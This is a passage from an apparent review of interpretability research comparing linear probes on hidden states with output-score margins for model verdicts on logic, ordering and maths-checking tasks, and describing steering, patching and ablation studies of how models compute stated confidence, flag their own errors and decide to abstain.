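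Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions and all 503 extra foils, so its answers gave no indication of which conclusions were valid. Its accuracy on the balanced set was exactly 50%, and changing the order of the two options made no difference.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for every structure. The probe's accuracy was 89.8% and its AUROC was 0.964, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 on every structure. A separate text encoder reached an AUROC of 0.642, and a count of the words shared by the premises and conclusion reached 0.759. The probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 in the first few layers and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. We would expect this pattern if the model computes the verdict instead of copying it from the wording.

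The probe read the hidden state at the model's own answer token. The model always answered YES, so it was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid, and the same 0.964 also measures how well the probe separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Because the answer never varied, the probe could not have succeeded by detecting which answer the model had given. But the information isn't specific to this model, since a probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, from a different family, scored 0.990 on the same arguments.

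### The margin and its threshold

To find where the verdict gets lost, Villuri and colleagues looked at the model's scores for its two possible answers. The output margin is the difference between them,

$$m(x) = \text{score}(\text{YES}) - \text{score}(\text{NO}) = u^\top h_L(x),$$

where $h_L(x)$ is the final hidden state for argument $x$ and $u$ is the difference between the weights that produce the two scores. If the model must choose one of the two tokens, it answers YES whenever $m(x) > 0$.

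The margin had an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. It was usually larger for valid conclusions than for foils, but it was positive for all of them. Its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance the researchers call the threshold offset. For example, if a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.3 and a foil has a margin of 2.5, the two are ranked correctly, but the model answers YES to both.

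To correct this, the researchers replaced the threshold of zero with a fitted value $\tau$ and counted the answer as YES only if $m(x) > \tau$. They again tested only on structures left out of the fitting. The fitted value was about 2.93, so the model's odds in favour of YES had to exceed about 19 to 1. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%.

That is about as much as any threshold could achieve. The average margins for valid conclusions and foils were 1.72 standard deviations apart, measured by the spread within each group. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, and its accuracy is

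$$\Phi(1.72/2) = \Phi(0.86) \approx 0.81,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The remaining errors come from overlap between the groups, which moving the threshold can't reduce.

The correction doesn't require labels, but it does require an estimate of how often YES is right. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81% accuracy, because half of the conclusions were valid. In ordinary use, a monitor wouldn't have that information. Estimating the offset from prompts with placeholder text gave only 55.9% accuracy. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) uses a related method, adding a fixed offset to the score of each possible answer. These offsets don't change how the examples rank on any one answer's score, so any improvement comes from moving a threshold.

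Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to about 82%. The AUROC of its margin rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem to have changed the point at which the model answers NO without making it much better at telling valid conclusions from invalid ones. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, its accuracy rose to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margin could achieve that, so the reasoning probably added some computation.

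The wording of the prompt also moved the threshold. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93), while the margin's AUROC changed much less. The link between accuracy and offset is partly automatic, since the answer depends only on the margin and the threshold. The stability of the AUROC is the more informative result, because prompts could have changed how well the model separates the two groups.

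Arbitrary labels caused a different failure. When models had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a margin AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin still separated supported conclusions from the rest, but it ranked them in reverse order, which changing the threshold can't correct.

### What is left for the probe in larger models

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
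|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free response | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion-parameter one in free responses because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. When forced to choose, it did slightly better than the smaller model.

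The probe's advantage over the margin almost disappears as models get larger. At 8 billion parameters it is 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.019. Anyone with access to the output probabilities could recover nearly everything the probe found. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their evidence covers yes-or-no verdicts on logic, but Gekhman and colleagues measured hidden knowledge on factual questions, where an answer's probability also depends on how many ways there are to word it.

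The small remainder may still be useful because it concerns the model's mistakes. Qwen3-4B answered 82 of the 1,200 questions wrongly, and the probe gave the correct verdict on 63.4% of those. Over all the questions, the probe was 95.0% accurate and the model was 93.2% accurate.

Training on human preferences did not create the offset. Before any such training, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES to nearly everything. The base 4-billion-parameter model had almost no offset.

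### Removing plausibility

A probe may also classify a conclusion by how likely it sounds, without using the premises. This is a risk because models themselves confuse validity with plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models on 1,280 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. For example, "All canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid although its conclusion is absurd. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without reasoning, it correctly judged all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. For invalid arguments, its accuracy was 98% when the conclusion was false and 68% when it was true.

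The model's internal directions for validity and truth also overlap. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed the validity direction as the difference between the average hidden states for arguments the model judged valid and invalid, and the truth direction in the same way from statements it judged true and false. The cosine similarity between the two was between 0.53 and 0.64, while directions for two unrelated judgements had similarities to the validity direction between −0.17 and 0.13. A probe trained to detect validity could easily track truth instead if the valid arguments in its training data tend to have true conclusions.

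Villuri and colleagues measured how much of their signal came from the candidate conclusion alone by rerunning the probe without the premises, and again with premises from another argument.

| Foils | Correct premises | No premises |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.962 | 0.817 |
| Role swaps | 0.915 | 0.592 |

With the wrong premises, the overall AUROC was 0.828, so the probe kept most of its advantage over guessing without the information that determines the answer. The main cause is negation. The premises describe what happened in an imagined situation, and a sentence denying it often sounds odd by itself. For negated conclusions, the candidate alone gave an AUROC of 0.933. Because 88% of the original foils reverse a statement, the headline AUROC of 0.964 mainly measures performance on the kind of foil that is easiest to spot without logic.

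Role swaps are a much better test. The foil swaps who does what to whom, so the sentence keeps its words and remains grammatical. The premises raise the AUROC by 0.32, which is good evidence that the hidden states reflect a comparison between the premises and the conclusion. However, there were only 46 role-swap foils. Across all 73 foils that use the same words as the truth, the AUROC was 0.897.

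Another way to remove both clues is to balance them in advance. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, wrote 10,720 short arguments so that valid and invalid ones had equal numbers of rules with negated consequences, and built half of the arguments from invented words. In one invalid argument, the rule is that a cool desk must be pink, the desk is pink, and the conclusion is that it must be cool. Probes read validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. In this case the models also appear to rely on nearby information. Deleting two dimensions of the hidden state in Qwen3-8B, or one in Gemma-4-12B, reduced their logic accuracy to about chance while largely sparing other tasks. The effect carried over to the arguments with invented words.

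### The maze task

Villuri and colleagues also built a task in which the candidate alone gives no clue to whether it is true. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two up. The candidate is a statement of where the ant ends. Each false position is the true end of some other path with the same number of moves, so true and false candidates come from the same set of positions. A probe given only the candidate scored 0.500, exactly chance.

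Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to detect. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

The result for short paths is evidence of a real signal, but it weakens the claim that the output already contains most of what a probe can find. The margin had about 83% of the probe's advantage over guessing on the logic task (0.387 of 0.464), but about 43% on the short paths (0.087 of 0.204). The output may therefore be a poorer guide when the model has only partly worked out the answer. A larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, looked more like the logic case. Its margin scored 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

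### Three diagnoses

These measurements lead to three explanations for a model whose yes-or-no answers are no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated output | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Verdict absent from the output | About 0.5 | High | Read the hidden states |
| No verdict found | Low | Low | Neither of these |

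Villuri and colleagues call these cases miscalibration, misalignment and absence. "Misalignment" here has a purely geometric meaning. The model computes a verdict, but the direction that produces its YES and NO scores does not capture it.

Qwen3-0.6B's outputs on the logic questions are mainly miscalibrated, with a small part of the verdict missing from the margin. The results for long maze paths are close to the third diagnosis. Those for short paths fall between the second and third, since the probe does better than the margin but neither does well. The results for reversed labels fit none of the diagnoses.

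"No verdict found" is the least certain diagnosis, because it means only that a linear probe could find no usable information about the verdict at the tested layers and positions.

The division also helps interpret results that report only a probe and an answer. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models questions about cause and effect whose evidence contradicts common sense. A probe recovered the answer supported by the evidence with an accuracy of about 0.97, but the models' yes-or-no answers were right only about half the time and tended to revert to common sense. This gap rules out a missing verdict but fits either of the other two diagnoses, which measuring the margin would help distinguish. A single new threshold may not be enough, because the direction of the error depends on what common sense suggests for each question.

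### A preference for "yes" that outweighs the signal

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) found a similar failure in Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and larger model, with its reasoning mode switched off. They put people in an order and gave the model one sentence for each neighbouring pair, such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The model had to say whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Each question also had an equivalent version, with the sentences shuffled and some of them reversed ("Bob is behind Amy"). The right answer was "yes" half the time.

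With at most 32 people, the model answered "yes" to 96% of the original questions about front and behind, and its accuracy was 55.5%. Yet probes at the best layer predicted the right answer with an AUROC of 1.00. The AUROC was between 0.92 and 1.00 for the equivalent versions, across several pairs of ordinary relation words.

The researchers split the model's output into a bias towards "yes" that is the same for every question and a signal that depends on the right answer. They measured both in logits, the units of the scores that determine token probabilities.

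| Model and relation (original questions) | Default towards "yes" | Signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, front/behind | 1.58 | 0.63 | 55.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, left/right | 1.67 | 1.65 | 69.5% |
| After further training, front/behind | 1.37 | 3.60 | 87.5% |

For front and behind, a signal of 0.63 is too weak to overcome a default of 1.58, so even a question whose answer is "no" usually gets a "yes". The last row shows the model after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers on other relations. Accuracy rose mostly because the signal became nearly six times as strong, while the default barely changed. In the experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, worked examples instead removed the offset and left the ranking mostly unchanged. A model that always answers "yes" can therefore improve through a stronger signal or a smaller bias toward "yes", and accuracy alone doesn't show which happened.

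The answer also becomes harder to read at layer 26 as the problems grow. The AUROC for the equivalent versions fell from 0.98 with 16 people to 0.75 with 64 and 0.54 with 256. Each size had only 30 pairs of questions, and Jiang and Zhai note that the answer could still be present at another layer or in a nonlinear form. Still, the decline means that the diagnosis can depend on the size of the problem even when the model and the rule stay the same.

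The probe's ability to read the answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the whole chain. The question is always about the two people at the ends, so a single premise about one of them is enough to answer it. If Amy is at one end and a premise places her in front of Bob, she must be in front of everybody. The probe may have read the result of this shortcut.

The failures also occurred in models that answered without reasoning first. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the original front-and-behind questions correctly without reasoning and 99.9% with high reasoning effort, on orders of up to 1,024 people. These results make a default to yes or no less likely to go unnoticed in current systems, which often reason before answering, though a model that does so can still be wrong for other reasons.

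### A correct answer can hide bad reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, studied models that reason at length before judging a solution. They made 1,001 maths solutions with the right final answer but faulty reasoning. Some put steps in the wrong order, some omit an essential step, some use a premise that the problem no longer contains, and some merely assert the answer in scholarly-sounding language. A model that only solves the problem itself and checks that the final answers match will miss all these flaws.

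The nine tested models each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but many failed to recognise faulty solutions. GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of them, while Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%. People solved 80.8% of an easier selection of problems and recognised 74.5% of the faulty solutions.

Sun and colleagues looked for an internal signal of whether a solution was sound in open-weight models by reading the hidden state at the end of the supplied solution, before the model began its evaluation. They trained a probe on sound solutions that the model accepted and faulty ones that it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds, but its accuracy fell below 50% on faulty solutions that the model had accepted. Sun and colleagues infer that a correct final answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

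The probe may have learned only to predict the model's verdict. In every training example, the verdict matched the quality of the reasoning, so a probe that predicted only the verdict would have scored just as well. Such a probe would necessarily fail on the faulty solutions that the model accepted. The researchers partly addressed this by training a second probe on all three groups. Its accuracy on the accepted faulty solutions stayed near chance, which suggests that these really were hard to tell from sound ones.

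The breakdown by type of flaw complicates that conclusion. It compares the share of faulty solutions that GPT-oss-20B rejected with the share classified as invalid by a probe trained on all three groups.

| Flaw | Model's verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% |

The probe caught 84% of the shuffled solutions, while the model rejected 22.8%. If the two columns cover comparable solutions, the probe must have caught at least 79% of the shuffled solutions that the model accepted, because even if it caught every one the model rejected, the other 61.2 points must come from the remaining 77.2%. This is far from the result for corruption. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model. These differences are not visible in the average over all accepted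 faulty solutions. The success on shuffled steps may have a simple cause. Shuffling often leaves the wrong step just before the final answer, and a probe at the end of the solution could detect that without evaluating the argument.

Sun and colleagues also probed the model while it wrote its evaluation. For faulty solutions that it went on to accept, the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. They describe this as the correct answer gradually overriding the representation of the reasoning. But by then the model had also written text approving of the solution, which probes on the later tokens could be detecting.

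The evidence that the final answer matters is stronger. The researchers took faulty solutions that the models had accepted and replaced the hidden states at the final answer with those for an answer one higher. This reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts in four models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The models may still have missed the faulty reasoning. In one example, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, which is a valid objection to the altered answer, but it did not detect the original flaw.

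### What a decoded verdict means

The value of these results depends on how the probe's labels relate to the model's answers. When Qwen3-0.6B answers YES to everything, a probe can't separate valid from invalid conclusions by predicting the answer, because the answer never varies. The same is nearly true of Qwen3.5-9B on "front" and "behind". In both cases, the probe decodes information that the model computed but failed to express. For the faulty maths solutions, the first probe may have decoded only the judgement the model was about to make. Its high score would then be weak evidence that the model could tell sound reasoning from unsound.

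A similar limit applies to accurate models. Qwen3-8B answers correctly about 94% of the time when forced to choose, so its answers nearly match the correct labels, and a probe trained to predict one would also score well on the other. We can tell which one a probe tracks only from the few cases where they differ, such as Qwen3-4B's 82 errors.

A monitor could recover most of Qwen3-0.6B's logic verdicts by applying a suitable threshold to the output scores. A threshold would work less well for Qwen3.5-9B on "front" and "behind", where the signal is weak, but reading the hidden states may help, at least for small problems. For a maths solution with a missing premise, neither GPT-oss-20B's verdict nor the probe was reliable, so an internal check could miss the flaw too.

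## Interventions: whether the model uses the signal

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to every logic question, although its hidden states separated valid conclusions from invalid ones. Only intervening on the hidden states can show how much such a signal affects what a model writes.

### Ways to change a hidden state

In steering, the added vector $v$ is usually the difference between the average hidden states for two groups of examples, such as answers that the model rated with high and with low confidence:

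$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{high}} - \bar{h}_{\text{low}},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at one position and layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Other methods replace the hidden state or stop later tokens from drawing on it.

| Method | Change | What an effect on the output suggests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Add a vector | The output responds to that direction | The new state may be one that never occurs naturally |
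| Activation patching | Damage the input, then restore one hidden state from the undamaged run | The restored state holds enough information to bring the behaviour back | That information may be the answer itself, which later tokens then evaluate |
| Mean ablation | Put in an average over many examples | The output depends on what the state held about this example | A second copy elsewhere can hide the effect |
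| Swapping | Put in the state from another example | The output follows something that differs between the two examples | The examples may differ in several ways |
| Attention blocking | Stop one position from attending to another | Information takes that route | Information may take another route when one closes |

The usual measure for patching is recovery, the share of the lost behaviour that returns:

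$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{damaged}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

If damage cuts a model's stated confidence from 0.90 to 0.05, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 0.26, the recovery is 0.21/0.85, or about 25%.

### Confidence before anyone asks for it

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran and colleagues used all five methods to find where Gemma 3 27B gets the confidence it states. Their prompt contained a trivia question and the model's earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to rate the answer in one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model gave its rating after a final colon. It might work out the rating only at that colon, or it might evaluate the answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve the result later. The line break is the post-answer token. Its hidden state cannot reflect the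 request that follows, so if changing that state changes the rating, the model must do part of the evaluation before it processes the request.

The hidden states in these experiments come from the model rereading its answer, so they are not exactly the states it had while writing it. The model reread the answer because the original prompt had put the rating instructions before the question.

The steering vector came from the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply encode whether an answer was right. Adding the vector at the post-answer token raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. These effects were strongest at layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, at layers 30 to 35, as expected if the model forms its confidence at the post-answer token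 and retrieves it at the colon. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer.

The stronger of Kumaran and colleagues' two main steering strengths didn't quite keep the hidden states within the range that occurs naturally, although they argue that their interventions did. The steered states had a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 90% of pairs of ordinary states fall between 0.998 and 1.000. Unnatural states are still an unlikely explanation for the change in ratings, because the weaker strength also changed them and equally large changes at the next token had no effect.

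In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averaged vectors, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the post-answer state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state at the next token recovered none of it.

The restored state might have held only the answer, leaving the evaluation to later tokens. The swap experiment addresses this by moving the post-answer state from a question the model had rated with low confidence into one it had rated with high confidence. The recipient's rating fell, and the opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign state causes. The effect exceeded that control and peaked at layer 26. Since the recipient's own question and answer stayed in the prompt, the transplanted state must have carried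 information relevant to confidence. That information may have been the question's difficulty rather than an evaluation of the answer, because the researchers matched the questions for length but not for difficulty. Swapping states between two answers to the same question would rule this out.

Blocking attention between tokens revealed part of the route from the answer to the rating. With a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9, stopping the post-answer token from attending to the answer changed about 20% of the ratings, mostly at layers 22 to 28. Stopping the final colon from attending to the post-answer token changed about 21%, at layers 30 to 36. Stopping the colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10%, no more than a control. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the direct route from the post-answer token to the colon had no detectable effect,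 probably because the more than a hundred tokens of instructions between them could pass the information on. Stopping all later tokens from attending to the last answer token changed half the ratings, and 20% still changed when only the post-answer token could attend to it, so other routes from the answer clearly exist.

The results mostly held for a numeric rating scale, for maths and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, patching and swapping worked, but ablating the post-answer token had no effect. Information about confidence had accumulated over the written reasoning, and the model could apparently retrieve it from there.

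The answer's token probabilities also explained only a small part of Gemma's stated confidence. Six summaries of the answer's log-probabilities, including the mean, minimum and first-token values, together explained 10.0% of the variance in its ratings. Adding the post-answer state at layer 40 explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a second-order process, in which the model evaluates its finished answer separately from choosing it. The comparison favors that view because the six summaries leave out the alternatives the model considered and don't directly measure the question's difficulty.

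Better evidence comes from the last token before the answer, where steering, patching and ablation all had no effect on the confidence ratings. The hidden state there produces the probabilities for the answer's first token, so the ratings should have depended on it if they simply reflected the strength of the choice. At least part of the confidence computation therefore happens after the choice, though the result doesn't show that this later computation is good at finding mistakes.

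### Which errors the model flags

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions by greedy decoding, and it got 75.5% right. The model then saw each answer again and marked it correct or incorrect (Y or N). It marked 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Finally, it gave a second answer to each question, which raised accuracy to 79.2%.

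The researchers trained probes on the model's post-answer state at layer 30, taken before the instruction to check the answer. They compared these probes with predictors built from the model's outputs, such as log-probability and stated confidence. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the model will approve a wrong answer and, if it changes the answer, whether the new one will be right.

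| Model and task | Approval, from outputs | Approval, from probe | Successful correction, from outputs | Successful correction, from probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, trivia | 0.715 | 0.958 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trivia | 0.646 | 0.917 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma 3 27B, entailment labels | 0.567 | 0.813 | 0.512 | 0.862 |

The 0.958 says nothing about truth. Every answer in that comparison is wrong, so the probe is only separating the errors that the model will flag from those it will let through. (The paper also gives 0.892 for this separation, which is still well above what the outputs achieve.) Even a perfect forecast of the model's verdicts would be a mediocre lie detector for its answers. A right answer gets a Y with probability 0.98 and a wrong one gets an N with probability 0.32, so the AUROC for telling right from wrong would be

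$$0.98 \times 0.32 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.98 \times 0.68 + 0.02 \times 0.32) \approx 0.65.$$

The answer's log-probability alone reached 0.76. The probe's actual scores are graded, so they might do better than a bare Y or N, but they correlated far more with the strength of the model's verdict (0.91) than with correctness (0.46).

The instruction to check is the same for every question, so the question and answer already determine what the model will say. This makes it less surprising than it sounds that a probe can read the verdict before the instruction. The probe shows that by the line break, the model has already computed something close to a verdict from the question and answer.

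This verdict is partly independent of the signal that chose the answer, as the second-order account requires, though it misses about two in three errors. Among wrong answers, log-probability barely predicted which ones Gemma would flag, while stated confidence predicted this moderately well. If Gemma had based its flags on token probabilities, log-probability should have been the better predictor.

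#### Knowing which errors it can fix

The account also predicts that the hidden states show which errors the model can fix. Of the 1,764 wrong trivia answers in the analysis, Gemma changed 856, and about a third of the new answers were right. The outputs were not useful for predicting which ones. The probe scored 0.614, a small but statistically significant improvement. A classifier that used only word counts and lengths scored 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, though possibly on a different set of questions.

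Kumaran and colleagues get much higher figures, 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma corrects another model's wrong answers instead of its own. But Gemma had answered most of these questions correctly the first time, so a probe could predict a successful correction by detecting that Gemma knows the answer. In their main experiment, the researchers controlled for this kind of knowledge using the share of right answers among 20 samples, and adding the probe still raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.934. However, those figures seem to cover all the answers, most of which were right at the start and never changed, so we can't tell from them whether the 0.614 would survive the same control.

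The supplied errors were more useful for understanding why the model approves its own errors. In this experiment the prompt called every answer "the candidate's", including Gemma's own. Gemma approved 59% of its own errors, 31% of plausible wrong answers, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 2% of unrelated ones. Since the label was always the same, a preference for answers labeled as its own can't explain the differences. A more likely reason, suggested by the P(True) results of Kadavath and colleagues, is that a model's own mistakes look plausible to it.

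#### Two copies of the evaluation

For the causal tests, the researchers measured error detection by $d'$, which compares how often the model approves right and wrong answers:

$$d' = z(\text{approval of right answers}) - z(\text{approval of wrong answers}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A model that approves both equally often scores 0. On 1,000 trivia questions Gemma scored 1.17. Replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut this to 0.09, and restoring the post-answer state at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, a recovery of 74%. Restoring nearby later tokens had no effect, although probes could read the verdict there as well.

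Ablating the post-answer token alone changed almost nothing at any layer, which suggests the model can do without that token's hidden state when the others are intact. This doesn't contradict the patching result, because patching tests whether one hidden state is enough when the others are damaged.

The last token of the answer appears to hold a second copy. Ablating it at layer 27 lowered $d'$ from about 1.20 to 0.82, and ablating both positions lowered it to 0.31. The post-answer token therefore matters once the last answer token has been ablated, as we would expect if each can substitute for the other. It is less certain whether the copies contain a judgement of the answer or the answer itself. The last answer token is part of the answer, so ablating it removes text to be judged along with any judgement of it, and the post-answer token may hold a copy of either. A swap experiment like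 the one on stated confidence could have helped separate the two, but the study did not include one.

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern of recovery and redundancy, but hiding the answer lowered its $d'$ only from 1.44 to 0.83. It kept more than half of its apparent ability to detect errors, probably because the question alone shows how likely the model is to be wrong. Gemma lost almost all of this apparent ability when the answer was hidden, so its verdicts give a monitor much better evidence that the model checked the answer itself.

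#### Entailment labels

The replication on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, comes closer to a test of consistency. The model must classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it, or doing neither. Gemma almost never revised its answers on entailments and contradictions, so the researchers analysed the 3,395 neutral cases. Its verdicts on these answers were poor. It approved 55% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, and among the answers it approved, it was more confident in the wrong ones. The probe still predicted those verdicts well. It also predicted successful correction much better than it did on trivia, but because there were only two other labels, the probe could have done this partly by detecting which one the model would choose next.

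A probe trained on the entailment verdicts predicted Gemma's trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934, so the two tasks share part of the signal. A probe trained on the trivia verdicts predicted the entailment verdicts with an AUROC of 0.587. Probes for successful correction did not transfer between the tasks in either direction. If the hidden states encode which errors the model can fix, they encode this differently for each task.

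### Whether the model stands by its answer

A model can also act on its confidence by declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first with four options and then with a fifth for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer them all. The probability it had given its choice in the first round predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when that probability, after calibration, was about 77%.

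Explicit instructions also moved this threshold. When told to abstain below a stated level of confidence, GPT-4o abstained more often as that level rose, but it was more cautious than instructed. With the stated level at 46%, it abstained half the time when it had 80% confidence in an answer.

The causal evidence comes from steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, though the extra answers were slightly less accurate. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the steps that might transmit it, attributed 67% of the change to shifts in probability between the abstention option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule for turning confidence into a decision.

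These effects are large, but they come partly from the way the experiment defines confidence. The steering vector contrasts questions where the model strongly preferred a real option to abstaining with questions where that preference was slight. Adding the vector could therefore push the model towards answering without changing how sure it is of the answer. The mediation analysis has the same problem. Under greedy decoding, the model abstains whenever abstention is the most probable option, so a shift in the option probabilities is nearly the same thing as a change in the decision.

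This study provides less support for the second-order account than the other two do. The steering was applied at the last token before the answer, where the model cannot be evaluating a finished choice. The hidden state there already explained 39% of the variance in the confidence that the model later stated in a separate run. In the trivia experiments, intervening at the corresponding position had no effect. The difference may arise because the multiple-choice prompt in this study lets the model assess the options before it picks one. Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence carries extra information about abstention. They describe this as consistent with a second-order process but don't claim that it establishes one.

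Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, then asked what that extra information is about. Models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Later they decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models that did not reason first, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC across two question sets. Calibrated output probabilities mostly predicted the decision and the answer's correctness about equally well.

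A gap like this could arise even if the ratings contained only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict the decision perfectly but correctness imperfectly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that output probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the decision, but it predicted correctness at near chance. In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the post-answer state also tracked the later decision more closely than correctness, and the directions for decision and correctness were roughly perpendicular. Steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to its stated confidence changed how often it abstained.

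This changes how the earlier 38% should be interpreted. A signal can go well beyond log-probability, form after the answer and influence what the model does next, yet still mainly reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Such a signal would pass the fourth test for an internal signal, that the model uses it, but wouldn't help a monitor much in finding errors. This conclusion may be too strong for the trivia questions, where Gemma's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones almost as well as log-probability did.

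Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found components that cause overconfidence in two models with about 3 billion parameters each. They selected questions on which a model was confident in its wrong answer and became less confident when they replaced that answer with the right one. A small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of the excess confidence, and these were largely the same across different question sets. Steering those components in Qwen2.5-3B cut the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111. Lowering confidence on every answer could produce the same improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

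### A check that compares digits

A model can also detect errors without evaluating the answer in any general sense. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters short solutions to problems such as 5 + 8. Each solution stated the sum and then repeated it in a conclusion, for example that Jane has 13 apples. The researchers paired each correct solution with a version that had a wrong number in one of the two places, and asked the models whether each solution was valid. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of the pairs correctly, and the other three models between 86% and 99%.

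Bertolazzi and colleagues traced which connections in each network affected its verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdict. Many of these ran through particular attention heads, which are parallel units within an attention step that each set how strongly a token draws on the tokens before it. Some heads in the lower and middle layers attended strongly from a digit in the conclusion to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two matched, and weakly when they differed. The researchers call these consistency heads.

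A check of this kind should miss an error that appears in both the calculation and the conclusion. When "5 + 8 = 16" was followed by the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged only 12.4% of pairs correctly, usually calling both solutions valid. The other models also did poorly. Bertolazzi and colleagues then patched the states of six consistency heads from a solution whose numbers did not match into one with the repeated error, and the model called far more of the faulty solutions invalid. Its verdict followed the mismatch signal in the patched states, which contained no better calculation of 5 + 8.

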